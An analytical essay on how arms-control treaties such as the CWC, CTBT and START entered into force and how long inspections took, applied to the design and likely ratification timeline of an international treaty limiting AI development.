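Russia had not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention when it entered into force. It had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest declared stockpile in the world, and deputies in the Duma said that the country could not afford to destroy them on the convention's schedule. They wanted foreign money and a national destruction programme first. In April 1997 the Duma put off ratification but indicated that it would return to the convention later in the year. By autumn the United States was a party,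 other governments were offering help with destruction, and Russian diplomats were attending meetings of the convention's new organisation as observers. Russia deposited its instrument of ratification on 5 November.

The clause, as published on the U.S. State Department's site, binds latecomers from the 30th day after they deposit their instruments of ratification or accession. Russia, which held the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, was therefore bound on 5 December 1997, 220 days after the convention took effect and 1,787 days after Russia signed it. Several states of concern stayed out much longer. Syria joined only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus.

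The CWC's entry-into-force clause did not name Russia or the United States, so neither could stop the convention from taking effect. If the clause had named both, the convention would have had to wait for Russia, and the Senate would not have faced a fixed date in April 1997. Each government could have pointed to the other as a reason to wait.

### The CTBT: forty-four named states

The CTBT has the same 180-day waiting period and two-year minimum as the CWC, but the waiting period starts only once all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications.

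The list was one of the most disputed issues in the negotiations, according to *Article XIV*, an analysis of the clause on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Governments giving up tests wanted to be sure that their rivals were doing the same. A clause like the CWC's could have bound the five acknowledged nuclear powers while leaving India, Pakistan and Israel, the so-called threshold states, free to test. Britain, China and Russia pressed hardest for a clause that would prevent this.

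Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva listed the members that had nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. This formula covered those eight countries without singling out the threshold states. It also covered states that nobody expected to test, such as Peru, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because they had research reactors.

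India refused to support the CTBT. It wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons by an agreed date, and in January 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, proposed several versions of that wording for the preamble. The Acronym Institute's history of the negotiations, *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), describes the deadlock that followed. India would not join other non-aligned countries in a common proposal and insisted on negotiating directly with the nuclear powers. The Western nuclear powers would not strengthen the preamble unless India first promised to sign.

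In June, India announced that it would not sign the treaty in that form, and objected to the clause in particular. It argued that other states had no right to make its ratification a condition of their treaty, because this would expose India to pressure to accept obligations it had already rejected. India wanted its name taken off the list. The clause imposed no legal obligation on India, which could not be bound without its consent, but India was right that the clause was meant to put political pressure on it.

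The Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, so India could also block the text itself. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international physicians' group, recounts that negotiations ended on 9 August without unanimity and that supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. Bennett finds that governments have increasingly used the Assembly in this way when the Conference is deadlocked. The vote bypassed India's veto over the text, but the text it adopted still let India block entry into force. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan did so later that month. Neither country had signed the treaty, so the tests did not violate it.

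### How quickly the forty-four ratified

The states that have ratified the CTBT periodically hold a Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT. Its *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) lists the ratification dates of the Annex 2 states, which show how quickly they ratified. The date it gives for Britain, 6 October 1998, is a misprint for 6 April, when Britain and France both deposited their instruments of ratification.

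The treaty could have taken effect on 24 September 1998, if all 44 had deposited their instruments by 28 March that year. Four had: Japan, Peru, Slovakia and Austria. The running total after that was:

| Date | Annex 2 states that had ratified |
|---|---|
| 24 September 1998, two years after opening | 10 of 44 |
| 24 September 1999, three years after | 22 of 44 |
| 13 October 1999, the day of the US Senate's vote | 26 of 44 |
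| 24 September 2001, five years after | 31 of 44 |
| 6 February 2012, the most recent ratification | 36 of 44 |
| September 2025, after Russia's withdrawal of its ratification | 35 of 44 |

Many of these delays had nothing to do with rivalry between nuclear powers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo took eight years to ratify, Colombia more than eleven and Indonesia more than fifteen. If the eight required states that have never ratified had done so promptly and the rest had kept to their actual dates, the CTBT would still have entered into force only in August 2012, almost sixteen years after it opened for signature. Indonesia might have ratified sooner in that case, since it had wanted the nuclear powers to go first. But a long list of required states makes a treaty wait for parliaments that don't object to it and treat it as a low priority.

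### The Senate's vote in October 1999

Clinton was the first head of state to sign the CTBT, and he sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Helms refused to schedule hearings on it until the administration submitted other agreements he wanted to defeat, including the 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty. Democrats demanded a vote for two years. At the end of September 1999, after confirming that he had the votes to reject the treaty, Lott offered to hold a vote within about two weeks.

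The supporters accepted and then realised they would lose. Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter saying the vote should wait. But the Senate had set its schedule by unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused to let it change. On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes in favour and 51 against, with one senator voting "present", leaving it 19 votes short. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat without detection and that the United States could not be sure its warheads would keep working indefinitely without tests.

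Deadlines helped INF, New START and the CWC, but a deadline contributed to the CTBT's defeat because its opponents chose the date, and two weeks was too short to win over doubtful senators. More importantly, the Senate lost very little by voting no. The United States had not tested since 1992 and could keep to that without the treaty. Even if senators had voted yes, the treaty would not have entered into force, because India, Pakistan and North Korea had not even signed it. Supporters could say that American ratification would put pressure on other countries, but they could not name a day on which the treaty would start without the United States, as Clinton had been able to do for the CWC in April 1997.

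The clause can't explain the whole result, because nineteen votes is a wide margin and many of the 51 thought the country might one day need to test. A different clause might have made the vote closer, or persuaded the supporters to wait for a better moment.

After the Senate rejected the CTBT, the treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, so a later president could ask for another vote. Obama promised to seek one, but his administration put New START first, and the Senate never voted on the treaty again.

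### Who is missing in 2026

In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the CTBT (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*), and 188 states have signed it. The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists them: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

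Several of the states that must ratify the CTBT before it can enter into force have waited for one another. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) reviewed the states that had not yet ratified and shared the common view that China would do so once the United States had. Pakistan had said it would sign once India did, and India's prime minister had suggested that American ratification would prompt India to act. Egypt and Israel tied their decisions to security in the Middle East. The assessment is sixteen years old and was probably too optimistic in places about what governments meant by such statements, but it shows how a named list can encourage waiting. A state that lets others go first gives up nothing, because the treaty can't start without it, and it can blame someone else for the delay.

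Russia ratified the CTBT in 2000 but later withdrew its ratification for much the same reason. It said it was matching the American position, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an anniversary article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

The CTBT's entry-into-force clause provides a weak remedy for delay. If the treaty is not in force after three years, the states that have ratified may hold a conference on how to speed things up. According to FAS's analysis, such a conference has to decide by consensus and can't waive the requirement that all 44 Annex 2 states ratify. The ratifying states have now been meeting for more than 25 years. The 2025 draft declaration expresses regret at "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the remaining Annex 2 states.

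The treaty has nevertheless had some effect. States had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before it opened for signature, and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. All the confirmed ones were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three Annex 2 states that never signed. It is hard to judge how much of this decline is due to the treaty, because the United States and Russia had stopped testing several years before it existed. The restraint is also voluntary and could end quickly. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing, accusing Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny.

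Until the CTBT enters into force, its inspectors can only practise. About 250 experts are simulating an on-site inspection in Namibia until 20 November 2026, with 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026).

### Choosing a clause

Side by side, the clauses look like this:

| | NPT | CWC | CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
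| Ratifications needed | 3 named states and any 40 other signatories | Any 65 | 44 named states |
| Wait after the last one needed | None | 180 days | 180 days |
| Minimum time from opening | None | 2 years | 2 years |
| Result | In force after 612 days | In force after 1,567 days | Not in force after 30 years |
| Major powers outside at the start | China and France | Russia | Does not arise |

A treaty that needs only a certain number of ratifications will probably take effect, but perhaps without the countries whose behaviour prompted it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is an extreme case. It opened for signature in September 2017, needed 50 ratifications and entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

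The CTBT's negotiators ruled out that result by giving each of 44 governments a veto over entry into force. The risk of delay grows quickly with the number of states that must ratify. If, for illustration, each state had a 95 percent chance of ratifying within five years and decided independently, three named states would all ratify in time about 86 percent of the time, and 44 would do so about 10 percent of the time. The CTBT's real odds were far worse, since only 31 of the 44 ratified within five years and the holdouts were waiting for one another.

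A clause that brought the CTBT into force would have been easy to write. If it had required any 22 of the 44 states to ratify, South Korea's ratification on 24 September 1999 would have met the threshold, and the treaty would have taken effect in March 2000. But Britain and France would have been the only nuclear powers in it. People disagree about whether that would have been better. The inspectors would have had legal authority over the parties, and a functioning treaty might have drawn in other states, as the CWC drew in Russia. But the countries most likely to test would have remained free to do so, and the British and French governments might not have ratified on those terms.

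Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice, but with fewer countries to worry about. If any 65 states could bring the treaty into force, it might begin without the United States or China, and therefore without most of the leading developers. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which needs only five ratifications, runs this risk. Requiring ratification by the United States and China would avoid it but give each a veto, though they would probably insist on each other's participation whatever the clause said. The closest model is the NPT's clause, which named the three governments that had drafted the treaty and required a set number of other states.

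A government might reasonably ask that the treaty also wait for every country that hosts large data centres to ratify, in case developers moved there. Like the CTBT's reactor criterion, this would select countries by what they have rather than what anyone expects them to do. The treaty would then depend on parliaments with little interest in AI, and any of them could ask for something in return for ratifying. Negotiators could address the same worry by letting the treaty enter into force with two or three countries and then restricting sales of advanced chips to those that stayed outside. The CWC's trade restrictions worked in roughly this way, and they gave industry in countries outside the treaty a reason to want ratification.

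A treaty can also compromise between requiring ratification by listed states and requiring a set number of ratifications. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, has demanding conditions for entry into force, including ratification by every state in the region. But any state can waive those conditions for itself, and the treaty then takes effect for that state at once. A first group of states had done so by 1969. Cuba, the last country in the region to ratify, did so only in 2002, but the states that had waived the conditions did not have to wait for it. A similar waiver in an AI treaty would suit smaller countries better than the United States and China, since neither of those two is likely to accept limits while the other remains free of them.

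### Whether design affects ratification

These three cases suggest that a treaty's drafting matters a great deal. This does not contradict the null result that Andersson Sundén and colleagues reported for treaty design, because they compared treaties' contents, such as the number of verification mechanisms, and not which ratifications bring a treaty into force.

The paper's measure, the share of signatories that fail to ratify, is also a poor guide to whether a treaty works. The CTBT has a gap of only about 5 percent, with 9 of its 188 signatories yet to ratify, but it is not in force. The Outer Space Treaty took effect in 256 days, although its gap is 27 percent in the paper's data. Whether the CTBT enters into force depends on which states ratify it, and its gap leaves out India, Pakistan and North Korea because they never signed.

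Their explanation for the gap, which they did not test, is domestic politics. This fits the Senate's votes in 1997 and 1999 and the Duma's worries about the cost of the CWC. It fits India less well, because India objected to the bargain between the nuclear powers and everyone else.

*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024), a peer-reviewed article covering 1976 to 2020, examined how long states took to ratify. The previous study did not measure time, and the two reached different results on treaty design. In the 2024 article, states were slower to join treaties that imposed a high degree of obligation. They were faster to join treaties with precise terms and treaties that delegated more authority to a third party, such as an international organisation. States in a rivalry with another state also took longer, while evidence that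 alliances speed up ratification was weak.

The two studies are compatible, because they measured different features and a feature can delay ratification without preventing it. The 2024 study is more useful for forecasting how long an AI treaty would take, since it deals with duration and examines each state's decision. However, it covers only multi-party treaties, and governments choose a treaty's design with ratification in mind. States may accept precise terms and strong organisations mainly in treaties they already intend to join. If so, adding those features to a treaty they dislike would not speed up ratification.

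Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise another doubt about applying any of this to AI. Companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules, so strict limits might provoke more resistance from AI developers than they did from defence ministries. An AI treaty between the United States and China would also place heavy obligations on two rivals, and both conditions were associated with slower ratification in the 2024 study. Negotiators could do little about the rivalry, but they could define the computing limits exactly and decide before signature what inspectors would be allowed to see.

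## Time spent before signature and after entry into force

Governments began negotiating a ban on chemical weapons in 1968, and the United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Only a little over four of those 55 years fell between the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention and its entry into force. The time from signature to entry into force excludes the earlier negotiations and the months or years it takes afterward for inspectors to arrive and the parties to do what they promised. Both periods would matter for an AI treaty, because companies could keep building larger systems during the talks, and the parties would probably not trust limits they could not check.

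### From the start of talks to signature

The length of a negotiation depends on whether the count starts at the announcement of talks, the preliminary meetings or the first formal session. The table counts from the start of formal talks, as closely as the records allow.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 24 April 2009 | 349 days |
| SALT I | November 1969 | About two and a half years |
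| INF | November 1981 | About six years, including a break of nearly 16 months |
| SALT II | 1972 | About seven years |
| START I | 29 June 1982 | 3,319 days (just over nine years), including a 15-month break |
| CWC | 1968 | About 24 years |

The U.S. Department of Defense gives the date for New START, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology* gives the date for START I. The other three treaties reached signature faster. The NPT was signed a little under three years after the first American draft in August 1965, and the CTBT was signed two years and eight months after formal negotiations opened in January 1994. START II was signed about a year after the Soviet collapse.

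For START I, the choice of start date makes little difference. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, dates the talks from May 1982, probably because Reagan announced them in a speech on 9 May. The delegations first met in Geneva seven weeks later. For INF, counting from the preliminary discussions of autumn 1980 adds about a year. The CWC figure changes most, falling from 24 years to about 13 if the count starts in 1980, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons. The early talks had made little progress, and negotiations stalled over verification until the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections, which let one party demand a short-notice visit to a suspected site on another's territory.

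The INF and START I negotiations were interrupted at about the same time. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks on 23 November 1983 as American missiles arrived in Europe, and two weeks later they refused to set a date for resuming START. Both negotiations restarted in March 1985. Even without the break, START I would have taken almost eight years to negotiate.

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on START I's eventual limits for missiles, bombers and warheads at Reykjavik in October 1986, 1,753 days before Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty. Much of the remaining work was deciding what to count and how to check it. The United States wanted to ban mobile missiles because they were hard to verify, and did not offer to drop that demand until September 1989. The two sides did not settle how many cruise missiles each bomber would count as carrying until May 1990. The Soviet Union also held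 up START for years by linking it to limits on American missile defence. Negotiators of an AI treaty might agree on a computing limit at a summit and then spend years working out how to measure a training run that a company splits between several data centres.

Negotiations can also speed up late. Sokov compares them to climbing a hill: once the delegations are over the top, each government makes decisions faster and is readier to compromise. In the INF talks, for example, the two sides made little progress for years, but Reagan signed the treaty 279 days after the United States presented a draft on 4 March 1987. Sokov's other example is the test ban talks, which began in the late 1950s and were deadlocked until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within months.

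Bennett found that in most cases officials and experts had worked on definitions and verification for years, sometimes decades, before formal negotiations opened. If so, judging by the length of the formal talks underestimates both the work a treaty needs and how quickly governments can act once that work is ready. Experts could develop ways to measure and inspect AI development before any government agreed to negotiate, which might later save years.

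A first AI treaty would probably take longer to negotiate than New START did. New START replaced START I, under which American and Russian inspectors had visited each other's bases for almost 15 years, as the Arms Control Association's *New START* describes. SALT I had no predecessor and took two and a half years, but satellites could count the launchers it limited. INF took six years and START I took nine, and both needed inspectors on the other side's territory. An AI treaty would probably need inspectors too, though a government frightened by a recent disaster might accept them sooner than the Soviet Union did.

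### From entry into force to the first inspection

Inspections under the American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties began within three months of entry into force. INF's first round, called baseline inspections, checked the numbers of missiles and launchers each side had declared. The treaty required them between 30 and 90 days after entry into force, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both countries began on 1 July 1988, the first day allowed, and finished by 29 August. An official of the American inspection agency recalled in the National Academies Press' *Challenges for the 1990s* that his teams had 60 days to visit 133 Soviet sites.

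START I's baseline inspections began on 1 March 1995, 86 days after entry into force. New START allowed inspections from the 60th day, 6 April 2011, and the first American team reached Russia a week later, according to the US State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011).

The wait for New START's inspections was longer than these figures suggest, because START I had expired on 5 December 2009. For 487 days, American and Russian inspectors could not visit each other's nuclear bases. Russia deployed a new mobile missile, the RS-24, during this gap. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview* reports that American inspectors first examined the missile at an exhibition in March 2011.

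The CWC gave each party 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the facilities that had made them. Inspectors began visiting declared sites in June 1997, little more than a month after the convention took effect. But Congress did not pass the law implementing the convention until late October 1998, eighteen months after the United States became bound. The law set out how international inspectors could enter American sites, including how to obtain search warrants when needed. An AI treaty that sent inspectors into private data centres would probably need a similar law, which could be delayed in Congress even after the Senate had approved the treaty.

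The NPT allowed much more time. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under safeguards agreements. The original parties had 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to start negotiating these agreements and another 18 months to bring them into force, which gave them until about the beginning of March 1972. Later members had to start negotiating by the day they joined. Some states took much longer than allowed. North Korea, for example, joined in December 1985 but did not bring its agreement into force until April 1992.

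Even where inspections started, they could miss a lot. The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities every year and detected almost nothing of its secret nuclear weapons programme, which other inspectors helped uncover after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted an Additional Protocol that gives its inspectors wider access. Each state must accept the protocol separately, and it was in force for 143 countries by December 2024. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if it allowed inspectors to visit only the data centres that governments declared.

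Some treaties don't provide for inspections, so there is no wait for a first one. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms control agreements had no oversight arrangements. They argue that verification requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides are vulnerable. Sokov and Bennett disagree about trust. Sokov points out that governments negotiate verifiable treaties because they distrust each other, and the INF talks, which began amid deep hostility, support his view. An AI treaty without inspections might take effect sooner, but the two governments would have to rely on their own intelligence to detect a forbidden training run.

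### What governments prepared in advance

INF's inspectors could start 30 days after entry into force because the United States had used the wait for ratification to prepare them. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported that teams were finishing their preparations as the Senate voted. Lieutenant Tamara McKenna, a team linguist, recalled taking part in two mock inspections in the United States and still worrying that she would not know the terminology. The agency that ran the inspections grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994 as governments signed further treaties with inspection provisions, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

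The START I governments expected the treaty to take effect within a few months of signature, so they agreed separately to hold some of its exhibitions and inspections early. Between September 1991 and March 1992, the two sides showed each other their long-range missiles and bombers so that inspectors could learn to recognise them. Then the treaty stalled, for the reasons described earlier, and the inspections that would use this knowledge began three years later. The early exhibitions were still useful because both governments learned about each other's weapons during the wait, but they did not bring the treaty into force any sooner.

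The New START parties exchanged lists of the sites open to inspection, with diagrams, in May 2010, a month after signing, according to Defence IQ's *arms control and international security new start*. They exchanged full data on the weapons only after entry into force. The deadline was 45 days after that date, about two weeks before inspections could begin, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

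The CWC needed an international inspectorate, so its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in The Hague, which began work in February 1993. It wrote inspection procedures, acquired equipment and trained future inspectors. Hungary's ratification in October 1996 gave it a fixed start date to work towards. Without the commission's preparation, the new organisation could hardly have begun inspections in June 1997. Much of the four-year lag was therefore useful, although the commission did not need all of it.

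The CTBT's preparatory body has gone much further without a treaty in force. About 90 percent of its planned 337 stations and laboratories, across 89 countries, are operating. The network monitors for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the atmosphere, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The organisation sends its member states the raw data and its own analysis, and each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. Governments have been willing to pay for this even when they opposed ratification. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification but would continue to support the network.

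States that wanted an AI treaty could do something similar, for example by setting up a body to test inspection methods at data centres whose owners agreed. But the CTBT network works before entry into force partly because its stations can detect a test from thousands of miles away, without the cooperation of the country that carried it out. Inspectors of AI development would probably need to enter data centres, and a government that had not ratified could refuse to let them in.

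### From entry into force to full compliance

A treaty's prohibitions usually apply as soon as it takes effect, but the reductions it requires usually take longer. The INF Treaty banned production and flight tests of the missiles it covered immediately, and gave the parties three years to destroy the ones they had. They destroyed more than 2,500 missiles and finished by May 1991, just ahead of the deadline. Inspectors kept visiting for another ten years to check that neither side was making more.

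Article II of *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* allowed seven years for the treaty's cuts, in three phases. The United States and Russia announced on 5 December 2001, the last day, that they had met the final requirements. They worked on different weapons at different times, and some reductions began long before the treaty took effect. The United States started removing its Minuteman II missiles in July 1992 and destroying their silos in December 1993. New START also allowed seven years, to 5 February 2018, and the two governments completed the reductions that year.

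The CWC's deadlines were harder to meet. Parties had ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, until 29 April 2007, and could ask for an extension of up to five more. Albania, India, South Korea, Russia and the United States missed the first deadline, and Russia and the United States also missed the extended 2012 deadline. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States in July 2023, more than 26 years after the convention took effect. The American delays came mainly from environmental rules and from local and congressional objections to the methods of destruction. The other parties tolerated the delay because neither country had refused to comply and inspectors could see the stockpiles shrinking.

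Under SALT I, the two governments agreed not to start building new launchers for land-based long-range missiles after 1 July 1972, three months before the agreement took effect. The agreement required no reductions, so each side could comply by leaving things as they were. A cap on the size of AI training runs would be similar if it were set above the largest run so far. A lower cap would raise harder questions, such as whether companies had to delete existing models, and it would need a transition period.

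### The whole wait for START I and New START

START I and New START allowed the same time for reductions, so their totals are easy to compare.

| Part of the wait | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Formal talks to signature | 3,319 days | 349 days |
| Signature to entry into force | 1,223 days | 303 days |
| Entry into force to the reduction deadline | 2,557 days | 2,557 days |
| Total | 7,099 days (19.4 years) | 3,209 days (8.8 years) |

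Negotiations were the longest part for START I, at 47 percent of the total time, and would have been the longest even without the Soviet break. For New START, the reductions took the longest, at 80 percent. The time from signature to entry into force was the shortest part for both treaties, at 17 percent for START I and 9 percent for New START.

The seven years for reductions are weak evidence of how quickly the governments could have acted, because they chose the period themselves and it let them retire old weapons on a convenient schedule. For an AI treaty that capped future development and required no reductions, the first inspection is a more useful end point. By that measure, negotiations were the longest part for both treaties. START I took 4,628 days, or about twelve years and eight months, from the first formal session to the first inspection, while New START took 719 days, just under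 two years.

Ratification accounted for 26 percent of START I's wait for inspections and 42 percent of New START's shorter wait. If governments negotiated an AI treaty quickly because they had done the technical work beforehand, legislative approval could take almost as long as the negotiations.

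## What an AI treaty would have to pass through today

One binding treaty on AI already exists, and governments have been slow to ratify it even though it requires much less of them than a limit on AI development would. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It was still not in force in December 2026.

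### The Council of Europe convention

The convention has an easy entry-into-force clause, and no single state can keep it from taking effect. Five signatories must ratify, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, according to Eunews.

The Council of Europe's AI convention had ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU as a body. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. China had not signed, and the one ratification was the EU's, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

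The EU's ratification counts towards the five the convention needs, but the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. No EU member state has signed separately, so those three would most likely come from the fifteen Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

By 4 December 2026 the convention had been open for signature for 820 days, longer than the NPT took to enter into force. If four more governments ratified it before the end of December, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, 938 days after opening. It will probably take longer, since it received only one ratification in its first two years.

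The EU took 617 days to ratify, although it had less to prepare than most signatories. Its AI Act was already law, and it declared on ratifying that it would use the act to meet its obligations concerning private companies. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By contrast, after North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its government planned to study the convention and bring national law into line before ratifying, the Macedonian news site Meta.mk reported.

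*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, adds a political explanation. It draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a binding treaty in form that so far works mostly as a signal. A government that signs can already present itself as a supporter of AI rules based on human rights. If the convention entered into force, a conference of its parties would begin interpreting the text and monitoring how states applied it. The conference could not impose penalties, but over time it could create expectations that some governments would rather avoid. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because few governments would admit to this motive.

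The convention aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would not slow AI development, because it sets no ceiling on the computing power or capabilities of AI systems. If the United States ratified it, American developers could still train models of any size. The convention leaves each party some choice over how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures".

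The delay is only weak evidence of how long a treaty that did limit AI development would take. Governments lose little by waiting to ratify a convention on rights, whereas a treaty prompted by a dangerous AI system would be more urgent but also face more opposition. The convention does show that mild obligations and a low ratification threshold are not enough to make governments ratify quickly.

### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

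The most detailed proposal for limiting AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary on most of them. By superintelligence they mean AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want governments to prevent its creation until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

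The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve them in writing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would rule out training that companies were already doing. Governments would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. Because better algorithms can make up for less computing power, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence.

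The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later admit other members. Scher and colleagues want every other country to join the treaty eventually. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would be encouraged to accept inspections without formally becoming a party.

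The draft attaches several duties to entry into force, but its articles on governance, amendment and withdrawal don't specify which ratifications are needed for the treaty to enter into force. If the final text also left this out and the negotiators made no other arrangement, the default rule in the Vienna Convention would require every negotiating state to consent. That would mean two ratifications if Washington and Beijing negotiated alone, and perhaps a hundred if they drafted the treaty at a large conference. A government adopting this draft would have to add a clause on the required ratifications, perhaps modelled on the NPT's.

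The date of entry into force would also matter to companies. The draft treats all further training of a model created before that date as "post-training" and caps it at 10^23 FLOP, but does not try to stop the use of existing models. A company could therefore keep a very large model it finished during the ratification period, but would break the ban if it finished the model a month after entry into force. Developers would have a strong reason to start their largest runs as soon as the governments signed. An interim undertaking like the one that accompanied SALT I would reduce this incentive, as would making the date of signature the cut-off for new models.

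Delay would weaken the cap as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a wait as long as New START's 303 days, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have needed about 2.5 × 10^24 on the day of signature. After a wait as long as START I's, the same 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would have needed about 4 × 10^25. The draft allows a technical body to lower the thresholds quickly, but only once the agreement is in force.

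### Audits and exits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold if they submitted to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The paper calls this a conditional treaty because developers would have to stop only in that case.

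The conditional treaty would need to include the countries where the leading developers work and find a way to involve China. Scholefield and colleagues list AI Safety Institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not in China. The two governments would have to agree on a Chinese counterpart and on how far to trust each other's auditors.

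Their survey of earlier proposals found suggested compute thresholds for an international agreement ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference that negotiators would have to settle. Some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months. The Senate has never consented to a change in an arms treaty nearly that fast, so the treaty would have to let an international body make the revisions.

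Audits pose a harder problem, because experts can't yet establish that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify this. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that governments would have to prove a model dangerous before stopping it, and wants tests that could convince sceptics. Companies could then continue while auditors argued, and the treaty might never pause anything. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty proposals, think developers should have to provide evidence of safety instead, though a company might have no way to do so.

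Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how limits on AI should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a treaty capping the computing power used in training, and recommends that it last five years. A new organisation would use that time to work out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions for doing so, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse. If extraordinary events occurred, a country could withdraw with four months' notice.

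Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre, which took about four months. If a country outside the treaty began building one, the parties would have time to leave and keep their lead. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Finke's terms would probably be easier for the Senate to accept, but they would make the treaty more fragile. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

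NATO has 32 members, so Finke's group contains 33 governments. The treaty wouldn't have to require all of them to ratify, and such a requirement would be risky. If each state had a 95 percent chance of ratifying within five years, the same illustrative odds used for the CTBT, the chance of all 33 ratifying in that time would be about 18 percent, compared with 90 percent for the United States and China alone. The five-year term should also start at entry into force. If it ended on a fixed date five years after signature, a wait as long as START I's would use up two-thirds of it.

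### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has proposed a text like any of these. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the American side called it a "super intelligence" dialogue. In November the two countries reached an unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions. Neither legislature has a text to approve, and the Vienna Convention's rules on ratification don't cover the understanding because they apply only to written agreements.

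Scher and colleagues sketch a plan that starts with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, then adds secure communication channels and yearly exchanges of information before moving to negotiations on training limits. The two governments are at or near the start of that plan. An exchange of information would help later negotiators, but even SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. The start of a dialogue is a poor point from which to measure how long a treaty takes, since the governments have not agreed that the dialogue's purpose is a treaty.

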